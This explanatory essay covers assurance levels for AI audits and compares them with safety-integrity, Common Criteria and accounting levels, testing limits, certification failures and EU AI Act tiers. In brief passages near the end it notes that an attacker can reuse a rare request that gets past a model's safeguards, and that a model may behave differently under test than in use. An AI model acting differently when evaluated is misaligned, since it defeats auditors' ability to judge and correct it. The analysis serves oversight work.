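# Assurance levels for AI systems and how far regulation can reach

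## What an assurance level is and what it is for

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an outside check supports. In AI, the check may cover one system or the whole company that built it. The grade reflects the strength of the evidence, regardless of whether the findings were good or bad. Accountants already use such levels. The international auditing board's *Glossary* (2009) recognises two types of engagement, one for "reasonable" and one for "limited" assurance. The annual accounts of public companies need reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the two.

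The central proposal for AI dates from January 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four AI Assurance Levels, from limited (AAL-1) to very high assurance (AAL-4). They designed them for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to head policy work at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for such audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its reason for existing, Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, is that companies should not be the only ones certifying their own guardrails. (The abbreviation has another life in digital identity, where AAL stands for Authenticator Assurance Level and has nothing to do with AI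 audits.)

### From a claim to someone who relies on it

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant for its emergency department. The software reads the nurse's notes and first measurements for each arriving patient and proposes one of five degrees of urgency. The company that sells it is the developer, because it also trained the general-purpose model inside it. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work and had no part in the training. An auditor, independent of both, checks the developer's claims using information that the public does not have. A regulator can set the rules that the product must meet, decide who may act as an auditor, and punish negligent auditors.

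Assurance starts with a claim that an auditor can test, such as "Of the patients who need treatment at once, the assistant marks fewer than one in a thousand as able to wait." A claim like "The assistant is safe" is too vague, because nobody could say what evidence would settle it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. A note to the definition ties that confidence to specific claims and to credible evidence for them.

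The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the claim and writes a conclusion. The hospital's board may then rely on that conclusion when it signs the contract, or a nurse may rely on it during a busy night shift. Under an Australian accounting standard, the *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), the purpose of the conclusion is to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for what is being reviewed.

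*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, applies the accountants' list of requirements to AI. An engagement needs three parties (someone responsible, someone who checks, and someone who uses the result), a subject matter that the checker can measure, criteria to measure it against, enough good evidence, and a conclusion. The paper also describes two problems that can make assurance fail. An organisation has an information problem if it cannot find out whether its system deserves trust, and a communication problem if it knows but cannot convey this to people who lack the expertise to judge. Either problem can lead the hospital to trust a bad product or refuse a good one. Better tests and deeper access help with the information problem. Grading the result mostly helps with the communication problem, and its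 success depends on how people read the grade.

The hospital would need more than one audit. Brundage and colleagues leave aside companies that only deploy or integrate other people's models, so an AAL would describe an audit of the developer. It would provide little evidence of whether nurses at this hospital overrule the assistant when they should. That requires a separate check, and they argue that such a downstream check is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

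### Four scales that share the words "level" and "tier"

People who write about AI governance use "level" and "tier" for at least four different things. The triage assistant has a position on each of these scales, and its position on one can't be inferred from its position on another.

| Scale | Question it answers | The triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | How much harm could the system do in this use? | High: a wrong category can leave a dying patient in the waiting room |
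| Capability threshold | Has the model acquired a stated ability that calls for stricter safeguards? | Not crossed: the model gives no real help with, say, building a biological weapon |
| Integrity level | How dependable must a given safety function be? | High for one part: the alarm that overrides the assistant when a patient's oxygen falls too low |
| Assurance level | How sure can the checker be of the finding? | Low: an auditor spent two weeks on it and used the developer's own test cases |

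The risk tier depends on the use. If the hospital used the same model to sort complaints about parking, the tier would drop even though the model had not changed. A capability threshold applies to the model itself, wherever anyone uses it. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US telecommunications agency, distinguishes the two. Many who wrote to the agency wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect people's safety or rights. Others wanted it for highly capable models as such, with certification before release or disclosures to government. A US executive order of the time, since revoked, took the capability approach and required developers of certain models more capable than any yet released to report to the federal government. Either approach alone would miss some cases. A capability threshold would miss the triage assistant, which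 has unremarkable abilities but is put to a dangerous use. Tiers based on use could miss a model that is able to break into computer networks but is only used to summarise minutes.

An integrity level is a requirement for how dependable a part must be. The oxygen alarm needs a high level because it must work when the assistant is wrong, so it can hardly ever fail. Assigning that level does not make the alarm dependable. Somebody still has to find out whether it is, and assurance concerns how sure they can be of the answer.

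Much of the confusion is understandable, because rules often tie the scales together. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the engineers' association IEEE explained that the developer must do more rigorous checking as the integrity level rises. A regulator may likewise demand a more thorough audit for a higher risk tier. This is sensible policy, but it makes it easy to conclude wrongly that a product is the safest because it had the most demanding audit.

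Suppose another auditor spends a year on the triage assistant, with access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the records of 40,000 arrivals, and freedom to interview anyone. The developer had claimed that the assistant wrongly tells fewer than one in a thousand urgent patients to wait. The auditor finds that the rate is one in fifty, and gets the same result at two other hospitals. This is a high-assurance finding that the system is unsafe. If the two-week audit of the same product ended with a clean report, a hospital that compared only the verdicts would wrongly believe the clean one.

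Brundage and colleagues accept that, in principle, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Their examples are still mostly favourable, because they expect the auditor and developer to work together and the developer to fix faults before anyone publishes the results. If this happens, most published reports at the higher levels will be favourable, and readers will probably come to treat the level itself as a sign of safety.

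Some rating schemes deliberately merge the scales. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) give a whole AI system one of four grades. Grade 1 means that the assessors had too little access to judge. Grades 2 to 4 require adequate access and rank the system from failing the baseline that the industry expects to matching best practice. The researchers tried their method on a large private firm's document-tagging tool, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. A single scale is convenient for a manager who wants to know what to fix, but less useful to an outsider deciding how far to rely on the result. A grade 1 system may be better or worse than a grade 2 system, because the assessors couldn't judge it. The outsider also can't tell from a grade 4 whether it rests on a handful of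 interviews or a year of testing, because the scheme records access only as adequate or inadequate.

The vocabulary also differs. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a somewhat punitive check of outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for a broader, more constructive review that also covers how people built the system. Brundage and colleagues call their whole process an audit and its result assurance.

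### What the grades are for

The simplest use of an assurance level is to show readers how much they can rely on a finding. An auditor who looked for ten days and one who looked everywhere for a year could both report, "We found no dangerous errors." If the finding comes with an assurance level, the hospital can begin a supervised trial based on the ten-day audit and wait for a stronger finding before it lets the assistant decide the order of the queue.

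A well-defined grade also specifies what the auditor took on trust. In the two-week check of the triage assistant, the auditor assumed that the developer had supplied the version it ships to hospitals, that nobody had picked the test cases to flatter the product, and that the developer's account of its training data was true. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the auditor made no mistakes. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, auditors take fewer such things on trust at each higher level. Audits at the low levels can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud. AAL-4 is for cases where the reader needs confidence even if the company is trying hard to deceive.

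Checking costs money and staff time, so the depth of the check should depend on what a mistake would cost. The reasoning fits in one line. Let *C* be the extra cost of the next level up, *p* the amount by which it lowers the chance of a wrong conclusion, and *L* the loss if someone acts on a wrong conclusion. The higher level is worth buying when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If the deeper audit of the triage assistant cost $600,000 more and cut the chance of missing a serious flaw from 10% to 4%, it would pay for itself when a missed flaw did more than $10 million of harm. A missed flaw in an emergency department could easily do that much harm, but one in the handling of parking complaints never would. These figures are made up, and nobody has real ones. Brundage and colleagues describe in words what each level can and cannot detect but give no error rates, so the choice remains a judgement. They suggest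 lower levels where an audit error would be less severe, and higher ones where people worry more about the risk or where the company has strong reasons to cut corners. They argue that a single kind of audit would be too weak for the gravest uses or too burdensome for the rest.

The remaining purpose of assurance levels is commercial and legal. A buyer, insurer or legislator who wants an "independent audit" has to say what counts as one. Without a definition, a developer can buy the cheapest check that fits the phrase and make the same claim as a competitor who paid for a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection. With named levels, a hospital can specify the one it requires in a tender. An insurer could offer better terms to a business that builds on an audited model, and Brundage and colleagues point to an underwriting standard along those lines from AIUC, a company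 that insures AI. They also expect audits to help a deployer show in court that it had taken reasonable care before the harm occurred.

### Whether readers trust a grade too much

All this assumes that people read the grade correctly. The main doubt about assurance levels is that people will see that an independent expert has signed something and trust it more than the evidence supports. Financial auditors have long had this problem, which they call the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, when the auditor has promised much less.

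The closest evidence comes from company sustainability reports. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave experienced auditors and MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, the same disclosure about a manufacturer's water use. Each participant also received an auditor's report giving either reasonable or limited assurance, then rated on 11-point scales how confident they were that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The students were less confident under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance, but their confidence did not fall far enough. It was still significantly higher than the auditors' (p = 0.040), whereas under reasonable assurance the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.665).

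The students gave too little weight to the limited report's warning that a review is substantially narrower than a full examination. They had to answer questions about the report correctly before they could continue, so inattention does not explain the result. The experiment does assume that the auditors' confidence was the right amount, and a hospital board may not read a report as MBA students do. Even so, the finding is awkward for the AI proposal, because the gap appeared at the weaker level of assurance and AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance". Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and they concede that some other professions would not call such an engagement an audit.

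But leaving out the grade makes matters worse. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published reports on their models often omitted how outside evaluators had worked, and sometimes did not name the evaluators. The MBA students at least moved in the right direction, but a reader of such a report has no basis for deciding how much to discount it.

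The wording of a report matters more here than its label. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested reports with and without a passage comparing the amount of evidence and the assurance with those of the other type of engagement. Without the passage, readers could not tell limited from reasonable assurance. When only the limited assurance report included it, as the rules then required, better-informed readers could tell them apart. When both reports included it, less-informed readers could too. Telling two levels apart is still easier than trusting each by the right amount, and Bhaskar and colleagues' students did the first but not the second. But the experiment suggests that an auditor of the triage assistant should print beside the grade that the check lasted two weeks, that the developer chose the test cases, and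 that in an audit at the next level the auditor would have chosen them.

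## How engineering, security and accounting standards derive their levels

Safety engineers derive a level from the harm a failure would cause, while security evaluators and accountants derive theirs from how thorough the examination was. People who propose levels for AI borrow from both methods, so this section explains how each one works and what its users can prove.

### Levels that start from harm

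IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that run on electronics and software, such as the system that shuts down a chemical reactor when it overheats. Its four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, come from a division:

required probability of failure = tolerable accident rate ÷ accident rate without the safeguard.

Suppose a reactor would burst once in ten years if nothing intervened, and the owner and the regulator will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it (10 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0005). Safety integrity level (SIL) 3 covers failure probabilities from 0.0001 up to 0.001, so the plant needs a SIL 3 system.

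The result depends on how sound the two rates are. The tolerable rate is a choice, which ABB, a seller of such systems, describes in a brochure as stating what is "deemed reasonable" for both the frequency of an event and its consequences. The other rate is an estimate. An estimate of 0.6 a year would have given SIL 4 by the same division, and 0.04 a year would have given SIL 2. Unless the ordinary control equipment was designed to the standard, engineers may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about 0.09 times a year. Engineers with no usable figures can use a qualitative method instead. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) gives examples of both quantitative and qualitative methods, and the choice between them depends on the industry and the circumstances.

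Aviation engineers ask how bad the worst outcome of a failure would be and assign a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E. Level A applies if a failure could bring down the aircraft, and level E if it would have no effect on safety. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists the objectives for each level: 71 at A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At level A, for example, testers must show that each condition in every decision in the code can by itself change that decision's outcome. Despite its name, a DAL is a kind of integrity level, because it specifies the care required of developers and is assigned before anyone has checked whether they took it.

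None of those objectives sets a failure rate for the software. The aircraft's critical systems must each have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour, but that limit excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even this limit leaves about a one-in-ten chance, for each system, of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

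### Levels that start from scrutiny

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The levels depend on how much material evaluators examine and how rigorously, not on potential harm. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test the product's functions against its documents. At EAL4, according to a definition jim (2002) posted in the mailing-list thread *Windows 2000 declared secure*, they analyse the low-level design and a subset of the implementation, and search for vulnerabilities independently of the developer. At EAL7, the developer must supply a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. According to a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), a product with a higher EAL is not necessarily more secure.

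A separate document sets out what the product must do. It may be a protection profile, which lists requirements for a whole class of products, such as operating systems, along with assumptions about users and attackers. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro explains that buyers have to read this document because a program that very reliably paints the screen red could be evaluated at EAL4, even if they need one that always paints it black. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a reply to that essay, points out that profiles are optional. Without one, the vendor writes the requirements for its own product.

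Accountants plan their work with a formula that looks much like the SIL calculation:

detection risk = acceptable audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk).

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain a serious error if nobody checked them. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it too. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of approving bad accounts and rates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, the audit can miss at most one such error in eight. If the company's controls are worthless, the limit falls to one in sixteen, so the auditor has to test more. Auditors often rate these risks in words, and nobody measures afterwards whether the 5% was right.

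An auditor giving reasonable assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states that the accounts are fair. An auditor giving limited assurance accepts a larger risk, relies mainly on questioning staff and comparing figures, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just below reasonable assurance.

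Brundage and colleagues base the AALs on what auditors examine and what they take on trust, which makes the AALs the same kind of scale as the EALs and the accountants' levels. Like those levels, an AAL therefore needs a companion document that states which claims the auditor checked and what kind of attacker the auditor assumed.

### What testing alone can prove

The engineers who install a SIL 3 shutdown system have a number to meet. The obvious way to check it is to run the system many times and count the failures. The best possible result is none, and the strength of that result follows from a short calculation. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

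(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a single failure. For a system that works continuously, hours of operation take the place of trials. A rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour takes 300 million clean hours, or about 34,000 years.

| Level | Failure probability per demand, below | Clean trials needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use, below | Clean operation needed |
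|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make testing practical when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

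Systems that act rarely are much easier to test, because testers can feed them inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, kept the same reliability target and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, a system that receives one an hour would need 32 years, and a system that receives one a month would need 16 days. They treated such slow systems as outside their subject, and warned that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

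A triage assistant, or any model that answers separate requests, is closer to the slow system than to the flight controller. Its developer could run 30,000 cases overnight, but most of the work is in judging the answers. To support the claim that the assistant tells fewer than one in a thousand urgent patients to wait, the auditor needs 3,000 urgent cases, each with a category that doctors agree on, and the assistant must not make that mistake in any of them. If it makes one, the auditor needs about 4,700 cases instead.

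Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance that the system survives a further *t* hours comes out as

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion. Someone who starts out with strong confidence in the system needs less testing, but their conclusion then rests mostly on that starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that anyone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less have believed the system would last a million from the start.

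Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In the test record of one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so a cautious tester has to count only the testing done since the last fix.

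Engineers get very reliable hardware from mediocre parts by using several and taking the majority output. If three separately written programs each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, so programmers working separately still make mistakes in the same places. Shared failures can also be too rare to notice in a test but common enough to make the calculation badly wrong. If programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year's test will probably show no joint failure. An engineer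 who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

### Why standards also grade the development process

The people who wrote DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the aviation software standard, looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors. They gave up, Littlewood and Strigini recount, because no method of the time produced figures they could trust enough for certification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar statement from DO-178C about predicting reliability from measurements of the development work. Aviation regulators therefore grade what they can inspect: how the developers wrote the requirements, reviewed the code and tested it. IEC 61508 uses both approaches, setting a numerical target for each SIL and listing recommended techniques. It highly recommends statistical testing for the final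 safety checks on SIL 4 software, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

We can reasonably expect a more careful process to lead to fewer failures, but it is hard to know how many fewer. Littlewood and Strigini supposed that a development method had succeeded in all of *n* projects and asked how likely it was to succeed in the next. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), so after ten successes out of ten there is still one chance in twelve that the next product misses its target. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old products met their targets. Adding a good process record to a long failure-free test raises confidence a little, but not to anywhere near the levels that aircraft need.

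They argued that under DO-178A, regulators wanted a very low probability of failure, could not prove that the software achieved it, and so certified it by another method that was insufficient. Regulators sometimes said much the same. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The software may still have been reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable, and give the example of American telephone switches that reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people learned this from years of use, after they had already come to depend on the switches.

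Another approach is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant's designers must provide any further safety through separate protection. One in 10,000 is about the lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate, so the rule keeps claims to those that evidence can support. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns against abandoning numbers altogether. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a team that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

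### Two certificates that offered less than they seemed to

Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in October 2002. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The evaluators had worked from the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which describes protection against casual or accidental breaches, among users who are assumed to be well managed and not hostile. The profile excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded outsiders, and it assumes that every other computer the system communicates with is under the same management. The official report, NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), repeats the assumption of a single management domain and refers to "a relatively benign environment". Connecting an office's computers to the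 internet therefore took them outside the conditions of the certificate.

Shapiro overstated his case when he claimed that an evaluator at EAL4 inspects essentially none of the code, since the definition of EAL4 includes a subset of the implementation. NIAP also records that the laboratory studied design documents, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and wrote further tests where it thought the coverage was thin. Shapiro's complaint about the requirements is stronger. Microsoft chose more scrutiny than the profile's required EAL3, but the evaluation still assumed a benign environment.

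Ten months later, CERT/CC (2003), a US centre that tracks computer security incidents, warned of the Blaster worm, which spread between machines through a flaw in a Windows network service. Windows 2000 was among the affected systems, and Microsoft (2003) had rated the flaw critical the month before. An attack from a stranger's computer was outside the certificate's assumptions, but that is probably not the whole explanation. An employee on the same network could have used the flaw to take full control of a machine, and NIAP did expect in its report that users might try to bypass the controls.

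The vendor of Windows 2000 sponsored its evaluation, and customers mostly heard about the level it received. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors should set their own criteria and not merely confirm the ones a company has chosen. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole from a part or a simplified version of it. The Windows 2000 evaluation carried this risk because it assumed a benign office, which was simpler than the conditions in which the software was used.

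Evaluators of the chips that protect secret keys in login tokens and other security devices assume that a skilled attacker has the device in hand. A narrow threat model therefore can't explain why they missed EUCLEAK, a flaw in these chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports that software from the manufacturer Infineon took a varying amount of time over one step in producing a digital signature. Roche, of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, first studied the step on a programmable smartcard with a similar chip. He then recorded the electromagnetic signals from a YubiKey, a widely used login token, and recovered its secret key. An attacker needs the token for a few minutes and can copy it after further computation, which took Roche about a day.

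The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels, although the evaluators were supposed to check that the chips could resist an expert with expensive equipment. Roche noted in a talk on the attack that Infineon had advertised the chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+. The practical danger to most owners is small, because the attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and expertise. Roche advises people to keep using their tokens, which still protect them against phishing.

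The eighty evaluations that missed the flaw probably weren't independent. If each had had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them missed it would have been about 0.02%. Evaluators who examine the same software by similar methods can share a blind spot, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Repeating an audit therefore adds much less confidence than an independent audit would, unless the new auditors use different methods.

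Certification also complicated the repair. When NinjaLab published the attack, Infineon already had a patch, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed an evaluation. For a time, a buyer who insisted on a certificate would have had to buy the flawed version. Germany's information security office later issued three new certificates for chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

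### What carries over to AI

The 3/*n* bound applies to an AI model as it does to a reactor's shutdown system, but only while the trials resemble the cases the model will handle in use. The emergencies a shutdown system must handle are fairly settled, but the triage assistant will face a new strain of flu, a bus crash, or nurses who have started writing shorter notes because the software seems to work well enough with them. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an ordinary program's reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and they knew of no method for converting it to another. The 3,000 failure-free cases from one hospital are therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will perform at a hospital with older patients.

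An attacker undermines the calculation more than a change of environment does. Suppose one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who samples 30,000 ordinary requests will almost certainly miss it and can correctly report a failure rate below one in 10,000. An attacker who finds that request can send it every time, with a failure rate of 100%. Security evaluators handle this problem better than safety engineers do. The Common Criteria include a five-step scale for vulnerability analysis, and the higher steps require the product to withstand more capable attackers. An AI auditor could likewise report how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and what access they had. The bound also fails if the model behaves differently under test than in use.

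The process rules are harder to transfer. Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network, because individual weights don't correspond to requirements. Coverage tests are also much less informative. The program that runs a network consists largely of multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so a tester could exercise all of it with a handful of inputs and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves.

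Aviation regulators have had to face this because manufacturers want to put machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA still ties the care expected of developers to the severity of a failure, but adds what it calls learning assurance, which in effect moves much of the specification from the code to the data. The developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component has to work. For a camera that recognises runways, these might include the range of distances, approach angles, weather and light. The developers then derive data requirements from that domain, show that the data cover it, train the model, and test it on data held back from training. They check the model again after converting it into the form that will run on the aircraft.

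EASA's 2024 paper covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. It also excludes models that keep learning in service. SAE and EUROCAE, the aerospace standards bodies, began work in 2019 on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, and planned to limit its first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

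A hospital and its supplier could follow much of EASA's method for the triage assistant. They could state which patients, languages and kinds of notes it has to handle, and collect test cases to match. The company that trained the underlying general-purpose model could not do the same for the model as a whole, because it gathered most of the training data before anyone had thought of using the model for triage, and the model's users can type whatever they like. An auditor could therefore use EASA's method to examine one bounded use of such a model, but the model's training would remain largely unexplained.

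The British nuclear rule transfers more easily, because it doesn't depend on understanding the model. The hospital can assume that the assistant is only moderately reliable and put separate safeguards around it. A second AI model is a doubtful safeguard, since models trained on similar data may fail on the same patients. The low-oxygen alarm is better because it only compares one measurement with a limit, so engineers can derive a SIL for it and test it by the old methods. However, it won't help a patient who has a brain bleed and normal oxygen.

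## How an AI system is assigned to a tier

Engineers can derive the integrity level of a reactor's shutdown system from two accident rates. Nobody has such rates for most AI systems, so legislators and developers assign these systems to tiers using facts that are easier to find out: the system's use, the computing power used to train it, its developer's income, its test scores, or how close it is to the best model of the day. The tier determines which duties apply.

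These rules often put the same model in different tiers. For example, suppose the triage assistant's developer earns $200 million a year and trained the underlying model with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model does about as well on general tests as the best model of eight months ago, and the developer found in its own tests that it gives no real help with building a biological weapon.

### By use: the EU's risk classes

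The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by their intended use. The European Commission's page *AI Act* shows a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet certain requirements, and minimal-risk systems have almost no requirements to meet.

The legal scholar Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), argues that a decision diagram describes the Act better. In simplified form, it asks four questions in order:

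1. Does the Act ban the practice? If it does, and no exception applies, nobody may sell or use the system.
2. Is the system a product that EU safety law covers, or a safety component of one, and must an outside body assess that product before it goes on sale? If so, the system is high-risk.
3. Does Annex III of the Act list the intended use? The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. If the use is not there, the system is minimal-risk.
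4. Does the system pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights? If so, it is high-risk. If not, the exception in Article 6(3) applies.

The triage assistant is high-risk because Annex III lists the triage of emergency patients and a wrong category can lead to a patient's death. A program that only looks for missing entries in a record the nurse has already completed might qualify for the exception, which can cover systems that only improve the result of finished human work.

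The pyramid has no place for a system that uses this exception. Its developer must still document the risk assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that registration is still mandatory after this year's changes to the Act but now requires less information. Such a system has more duties than a minimal-risk one and fewer than a high-risk one, and Gil Gasiola gives it its own level, "non-high risk". He also removes the "limited risk" level, whose transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, apply to systems of any class, so a high-risk chatbot has them in addition to its high-risk duties.

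The exception was controversial. The Commission's original proposal had none, so every listed use would have been high-risk. Parliament and the member states wanted a listed use to count only if it was also likely to cause significant harm. In the final text, a listed use counts as high-risk unless the developer concludes otherwise. The developer therefore makes the first assessment of its own product, and it saves money if it finds the risk insignificant.

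The Commission has tried to limit this. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines interpret the exception narrowly and treat connected systems as one, so a developer can't escape the high-risk class by splitting a product into modules. The guidelines will not be binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves any authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026).

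Sorting by use mostly goes wrong when a dangerous use is missing from the lists. Gil Gasiola points out that a risk assessment can move a listed system down a class but can't move an unlisted one up. He sees another gap in the exceptions to the bans. The Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. An exempted system is just as intrusive as a banned one, so he would make it high-risk automatically. Under the text, it would drop to minimal risk if no other rule applied. Emotion recognition is already among the Commission's high-risk uses, so the gap would matter for an exception that no list covers.

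### When the EU classes take effect

The high-risk class exists in law, but its main duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first of the standards only in October 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

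| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; transparency duties for some content generators already on sale before August |
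| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The triage assistant's developer therefore has until December 2027 to comply. A system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device has until August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have no such extra time. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect their models, restrict market access and fine the developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

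The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system now counts as one only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count, even inside a regulated product. This keeps many harmless features out of the category, but it also makes classification depend more on how the developer describes the system's purpose.

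### By training compute and company revenue

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the EU classifies such models separately. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Systemic risk means harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

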